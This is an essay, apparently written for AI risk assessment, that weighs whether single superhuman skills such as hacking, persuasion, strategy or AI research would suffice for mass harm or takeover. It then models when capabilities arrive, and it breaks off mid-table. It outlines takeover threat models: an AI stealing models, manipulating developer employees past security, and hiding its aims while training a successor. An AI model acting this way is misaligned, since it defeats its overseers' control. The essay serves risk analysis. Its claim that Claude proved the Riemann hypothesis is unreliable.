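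Our AI could use hacking to stop things from working far more easily than to run a country. To take control, it would have to keep the machines while people tried to unplug them, and get people to obey it. But hacking could also make up for skills the AI lacks, because a hacker can steal money, secrets and other AI models. Karnofsky points out that a thief who stole one generation of a model might find the next easier to steal. If our AI stole a model that was brilliant at planning and could run it, it would no longer be limited to its own ordinary planning ability.

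### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

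On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. For the one model they followed up, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, and adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

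Opinions about candidates seem to move less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The shift was nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to a real campaign.

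AI is superhuman at persuasion only if people do worse at the same task. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to conclude that models and people differ overall. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people of proven skill in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The experts included four world champion debaters, and the best performers could win £1,000.

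| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came mainly from speed. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

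Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, quotes a far more extreme scenario for persuasion, in which a superintelligence finds a pattern of sounds that puts anyone who hears it under its control. An AI that could do that might need no other skill to take over, but the experiments give no sign that anything like it exists.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 people in the UK. In the second experiment, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The AI instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. In the study with human experts, participants could donate part of a £1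 bonus. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

### From opinions to institutions

People give up very little when they sign a petition or give away 21 pence, but an official who breaks the law or an engineer who disables a safeguard risks losing their career and perhaps going to prison. No published experiment measures whether AI could persuade people to take risks like these.

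The AI's effect on opinions also faded in the expert study, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers followed up with participants 5 to 10 months later. If an AI had one such conversation with 5 per cent of a country's adults, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that would remain several months later. That might decide a very close vote, but the winners would still be human politicians, answerable to courts, parties and the next election.

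An AI also has to get people to listen. The participants in these studies were volunteers who were paid to talk to an AI, and conversations in the expert study typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, people can end the conversation, platforms can require proof of identity, and rivals can use AI to argue the other side.

Institutions have protections against a persuasive individual. A general talked into a coup still needs other officers to go along, and many dangerous actions require approval from several people. An AI would therefore have to persuade a group whose members talk to one another, and keep them persuaded for as long as the plan takes.

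A small group with unusual access is the more worrying target. Karnofsky suggests that an AI might manipulate its developer's employees into helping it get past security. In the expert study, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, so an AI that could approach hundreds of employees might find a few who would help. But the employees would be wary, and any of them could report the attempt.

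The argument about "persuasion tools" describes a takeover without a rogue AI. A party, company or government uses persuasive AI to win supporters and money, then spends the money on better AI and a bigger audience, which win it still more of both. If this continued long enough, its rivals could no longer compete, and the public might no longer want them to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe a related danger. Even if both sides of every dispute could use the best AI, its developer could decide which positions it would argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a leading developer already has a large audience, and regular conversations could renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade.

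The reply is that this route needs much more than persuasion. The developer needs an enormous audience, money and a strategy that lasts for years, and it has to keep its users even if they discover the bias. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and campaigners compete with richer opponents. The argument is therefore a better explanation of how people who already have power could entrench it than of how an AI with only an internet connection could gain it.

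Persuasion can do harm even when it doesn't bring control. Transformer suggests that extreme flattery from OpenAI's GPT-4o may have played a significant role in several suicides. A far more persuasive system with a mass audience could contribute to more suicides or inflame an existing conflict, but there is no good basis for estimating how many people would die.

### Weapons-related science

An AI with superhuman skill in weapons science is still only software, so it needs someone with a laboratory. Karnofsky distinguishes the danger that AI will guide a novice through making a known chemical or biological weapon from the danger that it will help a state develop better ones. Superhuman skill is more useful to the state, which already has staff and equipment. A government that wanted to keep its programme secret might also find using AI easier and less risky than recruiting the world's best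 scientists.

Karnofsky mentions the Nth Country Experiment as a template for testing this. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. A modern version could give scientists of middling ability an AI model and see whether they could match a top team on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

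Several barriers would remain no matter how good the AI's science was. Someone would still have to obtain materials, do the physical work and avoid detection. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial struggled even though they were given a laboratory. Governments can strengthen some of these barriers without regulating AI, for instance by controlling who can order synthetic DNA. Vaccines and other health measures can limit the damage after an attack.

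With a capable and willing human partner, this one skill could still be enough to cause millions of deaths. Covid-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, and Karnofsky thinks an engineered weapon could do significantly more damage than a natural pandemic.

Superhuman skill at making bioweapons would be much less useful to an AI that wanted power, because releasing a disease would not enable it to collect taxes or keep a data centre running. The AI could threaten an attack instead, but then it would have to make the threat believable, bargain with governments and stay hidden while they searched for it, all with ordinary skill. Its human partner would also have physical control of the weapon.

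### Strategy

Nintil makes the best case for strategy as the one skill that would be enough. The essay rules out advanced nanotechnology, repeated self-improvement and superhuman manipulation, but argues that an AI could still be very dangerous if it had fast reactions, an excellent memory and superior planning.

But the AI in the essay can do any mental task a living person can do, a hundred times faster. It can hack as well as the best hackers and deceive as well as the best con artists. The essay therefore shows that an AI may not need to be superhuman at everything, but it doesn't show that an otherwise ordinary AI could win by planning alone. Nintil compares conflict with an AI to war, where numbers, technology, morale and supplies all matter, and concludes that the AI needs "the right mix of capabilities".

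An AI that was superhuman only at strategy would make excellent plans but have only an amateur's skill at carrying them out. Its best move would often be to get help. It could work out which specialist to hire, which company to invest in, which official to approach and when to do nothing. Because it would be better than anyone at finding substitutes for the skills it lacked, strategy might eventually open routes that other skills could not.

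But the AI would start with little money, and building a fortune or an organisation usually takes years. Anyone it hired could cheat it or report it. Good planning also requires information that an AI can't deduce, such as what a government's ministers say in private. Nintil points out that an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however intelligent it was. An AI today is in a better position because it can rent computers almost anonymously and imitate people on video calls.

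The worst harm a superhuman strategist could plausibly do depends on who takes its advice. It could help someone who already commands an army to win a war or plan a coup, and great numbers of people could die. With only a small bank account, it would probably need many years of luck and secrecy to do comparable harm. Nobody can test this properly, because a realistic test would have to run for years against people who were trying to win.

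### Mathematics as a comparison

In November 2026, the AI Claude, working with a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The proof gave neither of them any power over governments, markets or armies. An AI can therefore surpass every human at an extremely difficult task without gaining any influence from it.

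That is weak evidence about the other skills. A proof has no effect on the world until someone finds a use for it, whereas hacking acts directly on the computers that run banks and hospitals. Nobody was trying to gain power with this proof, and it confirmed a hypothesis that many mathematicians had assumed for decades and were already using.

A mathematical discovery that broke encryption could matter far more. Encryption protects bank transfers and state secrets because certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. International Business Times has reported experts' warnings that AI's mathematical breakthroughs could endanger financial and government security. If an AI found a practical way to break a widely used code, its mathematical skill would let it hack systems that rely on that code.

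### AI research

An AI that is superhuman at AI research and ordinary at everything else might not stay ordinary for long, because it could train itself or a successor to hack, plan and persuade. A route to catastrophe that needs several skills would then need only one at the start. TakeOverBench's self-improvement scenario is based on this idea. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top AI teams had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each. An AI that could do their jobs might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more.

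Each missing skill would then arrive on whichever of these dates is earlier:

- the date when it would have arrived anyway
- the date when AI research skill arrives, plus the time the AI needs to produce the missing skill

Suppose, with invented dates, that AI research skill arrives in 2028.

| Missing skill | Date without AI researchers | Time to produce it | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 2030 | 1 year | 2029 |
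| Persuasion | 2032 | 2 years | 2030 |
| Running factories and laboratories | 2036 | 6 years | 2034 |

A route that needs only hacking and persuasion opens in 2030 instead of 2032, and one that also needs factories opens in 2034 instead of 2036. That route still has a weakest link, which is now the skill that takes the AI longest to produce.

Some evidence suggests that research can give a model a skill it lacks. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. They then had a small, freely available model write at least 12 replies at each turn and used the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. But human researchers did this work, and they relied on tens of thousands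 of people who had talked to AI and reported their opinions. An AI would need to get similar data, and collecting it could take months and attract attention.

Otto Barten named **computing power** as one of the limits on rapid self-improvement. Hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have to share the same expensive chips to test their ideas. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments, an AI that cut the thinking time to zero would only double the project's speed.

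The reply is that better researchers need less computing power for each discovery. They choose more informative experiments, learn more from small ones and find ways to train models with less computing power. If they also cut the time experiments take to a quarter, the project would go eight times as fast. This argument works only if small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models. People who disagree about how fast AI could improve itself often disagree about whether they do.

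**Experiments outside the computer** could be even slower, because feedback on a political strategy takes much longer than feedback on a hack. AI researchers could use historical records or simulated people instead, and a developer's AI might learn from its conversations with real users. But simulated people may not behave like real ones, so an AI might overrate its strategy. An AI researcher would probably produce hacking skill long before political skill.

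**Physical skills** need machines as well as software. Even if research produced a much better program for controlling robots, somebody would still have to build the robots. But an AI could hire people instead, and taking over through institutions that AI already runs would need little physical work. A shortage of robots would therefore delay some takeover routes much more than others.

The AI's developer is a further obstacle, which research skill doesn't remove. The AI would do its research on the developer's computers, and the developer would test the results. If the AI wanted a successor that shared its aims, it would have to hide this with only an ordinary ability to deceive. But even without deception, if neither the AI nor the developer knew how to control what the successor wanted, the successor could end up with dangerous aims that nobody had chosen, along with all the skills its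 predecessor lacked.

### Mass harm and takeover

The verdicts below are judgements, and the ones about strategy and AI research have the least evidence behind them.

| Superhuman skill | Enough for mass harm? | Enough for takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes, for damage in the tens of billions of dollars; possibly for mass deaths | Probably not, unless it can steal the other skills it needs |
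| Persuasion | Possibly, with a mass audience | Not at the level measured so far; it could help people who already have power to keep it |
| Weapons-related science | Yes, with a willing partner who has a laboratory and materials | No |
| Strategy | Yes, if someone powerful follows its advice | Possibly, but slowly and with a lot of human help |
| AI research | Not directly | Possibly, once it has produced the missing skills |

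Transformer is therefore right that AI need not be general to cause mass harm. Its exception for loss of control is less well supported, because an AI could start with one skill and acquire the others. If an assessor argues that a model is safe because it can't plan or persuade well enough to take over, the assessor should also estimate how long the model would need to improve those skills.

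## Measure how unevenly capabilities arrive

Knowing which capability comes last on a route to catastrophe is useful only if it arrives long after the others. If hacking, planning and persuasion all became dangerous within a month of each other, nobody would have time to treat the first two as a warning.

People who expect a short wait think one general ability drives every skill, so a model that improves at one skill improves at all of them. People who expect a long wait think skills develop separately, at speeds that depend on how easy each is to train and test. Both have good evidence, but much of it is about how skills correlate rather than when they arrive.

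### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how well a single number can describe a model. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

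A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 2, GPT-5 would score 50 per cent and GPT-4 would score 11 per cent. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

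On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounts for 81 per cent of the variation on average. But its errors form a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues write that one number can't capture everything a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity.

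In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham used principal components analysis to look for a second number. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its main weights were positive, so it looks like general capability. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at working on a computer by themselves and bad at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent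 Claude models still do better at software engineering than their general level predicts, but that the gap in maths may be narrowing.

### What the general factor might be

Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to build each skill.

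Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the prospects for a missing capability are different. In the deep world it arrives as models improve, whether or not anyone wants it, while in the contingent world it could stay poor for years if nobody paid to develop it. Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become outstanding at maths.

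Some of the general factor reflects progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything, so scores on two tests that include models from both years will correlate even if the tests have little in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives this caveat about its own figures, a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests from different subjects and 0.79 between tests from the same subject.

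In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) adjusted the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks for release date. The first component, or general factor, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation before the adjustment and 77 per cent after it, compared with a typical 40 to 60 per cent in people. So the general factor in AI is more than a side effect of newer models being better.

The correlation between capabilities may be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. Four models are far too few to confirm a change.

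Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but when five tests count about equally towards a factor, subtracting it automatically pushes the average correlation to about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained are better evidence of specialisation. Models that were unusually good at competition maths for their general level also tended to be unusually good at hard science questions.

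Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, so in a statistical analysis that ignores size, its effect looks like general ability. When Kearns included size, the dominant factor disappeared and several separate capabilities took its place. If Kearns is right, skills have improved together partly because developers kept making models bigger, and they might improve at different rates if developers began to improve models in more specialised ways.

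A general factor can also hide weaknesses that the usual benchmarks don't test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten leading models puzzles adapted from psychological tests. In one puzzle, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for pointless moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one version that showed the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when text accompanied the image. The 11 people who took the test did about equally well with images and text.

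Models may also have more than one broad ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity. A single factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation in their scores, and it remained after the researchers allowed for differences in reasoning ability.

### Rising together and arriving together

Even if one number determined every skill, so that all skills were perfectly correlated, they would become dangerous at different times because each has its own threshold. For example, hacking might become dangerous at 3.0 on Ho and colleagues' scale and persuasion at 4.1. If scores rose 0.55 units a year, persuasion would become dangerous two years after hacking.

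A correlation shows whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another. If every model scored 30 points lower on one of the tests, the correlation would stay the same, but models would pass a fixed mark on that test later. Conversely, two uncorrelated skills could reach their thresholds in the same month. A strong general factor is therefore very weak evidence that the capabilities a catastrophe needs will arrive together.

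A general factor makes the order of arrival more predictable. If every skill depends on one rising number, the skill with the higher threshold always comes later. But faster progress leaves people less time between the first dangerous skill and the last. If models gained 1.1 units a year instead of 0.55, persuasion would follow hacking after one year instead of two.

Measuring the wait requires comparing each skill with a fixed level, which some published indices don't allow. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scores models separately on subjects such as maths and software engineering, but rescales each subject to match the general index. It can therefore show that a model is unusually good at maths for its general level, as a similar index did for Mythos Preview's exploit building, but not whether maths is improving faster than software engineering.

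*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses human performance as the fixed level. A single scale breaks down once people are on it, because most people solve abstract visual puzzles easily and do little better than guess on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers therefore gave each person or model four abilities. They did not forecast one of them, performance on older question-and-answer tests, because nobody had run those tests on current models. For the other three, they found the following at the end of August 2026:

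| Ability | The best models | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Working as an agent | About level with a skilled generalist | Above a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with an expert by spring 2027 and above top performers by mid-2028 |

All three abilities have been rising, but they pass human experts years apart. The models had outscored the human groups on the science tests by 2023, though those tests mostly measure broad recall and don't show that a model can do research.

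The dates are uncertain. The researchers had only 6 per cent of the possible scores, so they had to add assumptions, for example that each new release in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by months or years. The date a model matches an expert may also differ from the date it becomes dangerous, which could take much less skill or much more.

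### Why some skills may stay behind

Researchers call an AI's profile jagged when its strengths and weaknesses are far more uneven, relative to people's, than a typical person's are. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives four reasons to think that jaggedness may last:

- **Some results are easy to check.** A model can practise maths and coding against a clear signal of success. Nobody knows for years whether a business strategy was right.
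- **Some information is hard to hand over.** A user can paste a whole program into a model. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages a research centre's finances, and who has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
- **Some work has opponents.** Nobody tries to sabotage a scientist's AI assistant, but an enemy will try hard to make a military system fail.
- **Some work is physical.** Many experiments depend on building a part, finding that it doesn't quite fit and building another.

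These reasons suggest that hacking should mature early among the capabilities useful for a takeover, because it gives quick feedback, even though defenders resist it. Political strategy should come late, because its results take a long time to appear, much of the information is in people's heads, and rivals fight back. A takeover route that needs only hacking could therefore open years before one that also needs political skill.

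The main reply is that AI could automate AI research and train away its own weaknesses. Toner doesn't dismiss this, and she accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most things or everything. But she argues that the order and spacing in which capabilities arrive matter on the way there. Her reasons explain why a skill would develop slowly, but they don't show how slowly.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide a profile that shows how unevenly skills improved between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. They rated each ability out of 10, where 10 means the level of a well-educated adult:

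| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The total rose from 27 to 57 out of 100, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. General knowledge had little room to improve, while memory storage started at zero and stayed there. The ratings leave out physical skills, and including them might have made the profile even more uneven.

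GPT-5 scored zero for memory and can partly work around this, but the underlying weakness seems to have persisted in later models. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to measure whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggled.

Rival models tend to be weak in the same abilities. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found more variation between abilities than between model families. An AI that lacks a skill may therefore be unable to get it from a competitor's model.

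### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness. For each test, they calculate how far a model is from the human average, in units of the human standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

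They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3 so one extreme score can't dominate the result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z scores across the tests. It is zero if the model is above people by the same amount on every test, or below them by the same amount on every test.

Their example uses two Gemini models. On a maths competition, the human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On a visual reasoning test, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the average.

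| Model | Maths | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The average of 1.99 and −1.02 is about 0.49, and each score is about 1.50 away from it, so the index is 1.50. With two tests, the index is half the gap between their scores. The index fell to 0.91 for the next model because visual reasoning improved much more than maths.

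This is only an illustration. Morris and colleagues say they are not endorsing these two benchmarks, and another pair could have shown the index rising. The two tests also use different human comparison groups. The maths score compares Gemini with experts, so its lead in maths and its index would probably both be higher if it were compared with ordinary adults.

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps rising while models still make basic mistakes, but doesn't measure the gap. The index might miss such a trend, since a skill that rose from 3 to 8 standard deviations above the human average would still count as 3.

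Coey also warns that judging AI by its worst skill is less cautious than it sounds. If a model's skills are very uneven, its other skills will be far beyond human level by the time its worst one reaches that level.

The index also doesn't show which skills a model is weak at. Two models can have the same index when one is weak at persuasion and the other at judging music, but only the weakness at persuasion could hold back a takeover. An assessor studying a particular route to catastrophe needs the z scores for the skills it requires and the level each skill has to reach.

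### Gaps in months

METR's time horizons offer a way to express a gap as a length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. If one skill's horizon is behind another's, the lag is the number of doublings between them multiplied by the time each doubling takes:

lag = log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon) × doubling time

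METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driving software. In science questions, maths contests and software, models could handle tasks that take people roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these time horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involved operating a computer by looking at its screen or navigating websites, their horizon was about 50 times shorter. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the lag was nearly two years.

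Progress has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that software horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days measured from 2024. A fifty-fold gap would take about two years to close at the 131-day rate and 17 months at the 89-day rate. The update covers only software, so these figures assume that the slower skill is improving just as fast.

That assumption can make a large difference. Tesla's driving software was doubling its horizon only about every 20 months. A skill improving at that rate would need more than nine years to close a fifty-fold gap, and by then the leading skill would have moved much further ahead.

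The gap for hacking looks far smaller. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found that two leading models, one of them Claude Opus 4.6, could complete hacking tasks that take experts about three hours, and that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. METR put the slightly older Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes on software tasks. At that doubling rate, hacking lags software by about five months. But the two studies used different tasks, and METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to more than twelve, so on that range alone the lag could be between zero and about a year.

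Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's comparison, the horizon for computer use was around two minutes. If the same pattern holds for computer use, nearly four of the 5.6 missing doublings were easy, and the lag was shorter than two years.

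METR also considers its comparison noisy, because for many of the benchmarks it had to estimate how long the tasks take people, and it had very few examples of skills with short horizons. The weakness in computer use may have had a simple cause, since the makers of the main test traced 75 per cent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, which makes them easier to train for than real work.

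Bigger gaps probably exist outside these tests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, which would take two and a half years at 89 days each or almost 17 years at 20 months each. Such gaps are also becoming harder to measure. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so once the leading skill passes that point, nobody can say precisely how far behind the others are.

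### How quickly a gap can close

A weakness can disappear from one model to the next. In the example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 per cent on the visual reasoning test, below the human average of 64 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 per cent.

Even a large gap may take only a few years to close. In METR's updated figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes on software tasks in March 2023. By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 had a horizon about 90 times longer. Equally fast improvement in operating a computer would more than make up the fifty-fold gap that METR found for that skill.

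A score near zero doesn't show whether success is one improvement away or ten, so it is hard to predict which weaknesses will disappear quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage. Two years later, GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning but still zero for memory storage. Ho and colleagues note a related problem with their own method, which tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks that hardly any model can do yet.

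Visual puzzles and software may be unusually favourable cases, because a computer can check the answers, which suits the kind of training that Toner describes. Nobody has a good test for some other skills, such as keeping a political alliance together, so these may improve more slowly, and people may fail to notice when they do improve.

Physical skills may take even longer. Driving was the only skill in METR's 2025 comparison that involved moving a machine, and it was improving much more slowly than the rest. But METR measured driving with a different method, and the data came from one company's cars, which are weak evidence about robots in general.

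Existing robots are already suited to some physical work. Toner gives the example of materials research in which machines can mix a new compound and measure its properties automatically. A route to catastrophe that needs only that kind of laboratory work could become possible well before one that depends on improvised equipment.

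## Turn capability dates into a danger date

The danger date is when the first route to catastrophe has all the capabilities it needs. The formula for it takes exact dates, but forecasters can only give ranges. An assessor who uses the middle of each range leaves out the chance that several capabilities arrive later than that, and the chance that one cause delays them all.

### An example with uncertain dates

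Suppose an AI could cause a catastrophe by either of two routes. Route A needs hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, while route B needs only skill at AI research. The dates below are invented. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of two years, so a skill has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within two years of its median date.

To find the chance that a skill has arrived by the start of 2030, you subtract its median arrival date from 2030, divide by two, and look up the result in a normal distribution table.

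| Skill | Route | Median date | Standard deviations between the median and 2030 | Chance it has arrived by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A | 2027 | 1.5 | 93% |
| Persuasion | A | 2029 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Long-term planning | A | 2031 | −0.5 | 31% |
| AI research | B | 2030 | 0 | 50% |

If the dates are independent, the chance that route A is open is the product of its three chances:

0.93 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.20

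Route A's median date is about 2031.4, later than the median for planning, its slowest skill. At the start of 2031, there is a 50 per cent chance that planning has arrived, but hacking or persuasion might still be missing, so the chance that the route is open is only 41 per cent. In about 27 per cent of cases, planning isn't the last skill to arrive.

The probability that both routes are still closed in 2030 is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, so there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one is open. If forecasters moved their median date for planning a year later, to 2032, that chance would fall only to 55 per cent. If planning never arrived, it would still be 50 per cent.

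### Dates that move together

The capability dates probably aren't independent, because the same computing power, investment and training methods improve many skills. To judge how closely two dates are linked, an assessor can ask whether learning that AI could hack two years earlier than expected would make them expect it to plan earlier too.

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a paediatrician who wrongly treated two crib deaths in the same family as independent, multiplying the chance of one, about 1 in 8,500, by itself to get 1 in 73 million. But crib deaths seem to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings, so a second death is more likely after a first.

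The opposite extreme from independence is that every skill in the example arrives early or late by the same amount. Planning is then always the last skill to arrive on route A, so the chance that route A is open by 2030 is the chance that planning has arrived by then, which is 31 per cent. AI research always arrives before planning, so route A never opens first, and the chance that at least one route is open by 2030 stays at route B's 50 per cent.

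| Chance of being open by 2030 | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | Dates move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| Route B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least one | 60% | 56% | 50% |

Correlation among the skills a route needs makes that route more likely to be open, but correlation between routes makes it less likely that at least one is open. Assuming independence is therefore not always the cautious choice. The highest figure, a 65 per cent chance that at least one route is open, comes from assuming that route A's three skills move together but independently of AI research.

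### A substitute for the slowest skill

Now suppose that software for managing long projects could do the planning instead. Its median date is 2028, with the same spread, and it is independent of everything else. It has an 84 per cent chance of being ready by 2030. The chance that both the software and the planning skill are missing is 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.11, so there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one is available. With independent dates, the chance that route A is open becomes:

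0.93 × 0.69 × 0.89 = 0.57

The software raises route A's chance from 20 to 57 per cent and brings its median forward from 2031.4 to about 2029.7, although the forecast for the AI's own planning skill hasn't changed. The chance that at least one of routes A and B is open rises from 60 to 79 per cent.

By comparison, bringing the planning skill forward by a year would raise route A's chance from 20 to 32 per cent. Making the dates move together has almost the same effect, and the software has about three times the effect. These results depend on the figures used, and a substitute that wasn't due until 2036 would hardly matter. But after weeks of refining the date of the slowest skill, an assessor may learn more from a day of looking for substitutes and other routes.

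### Carlsmith's chain of premises

So far the calculation gives only the chance that a catastrophe is possible. Estimating the chance that one happens also requires predicting what developers, AI systems and everyone else would do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this for the period up to 2070 with six premises, giving each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true.

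| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
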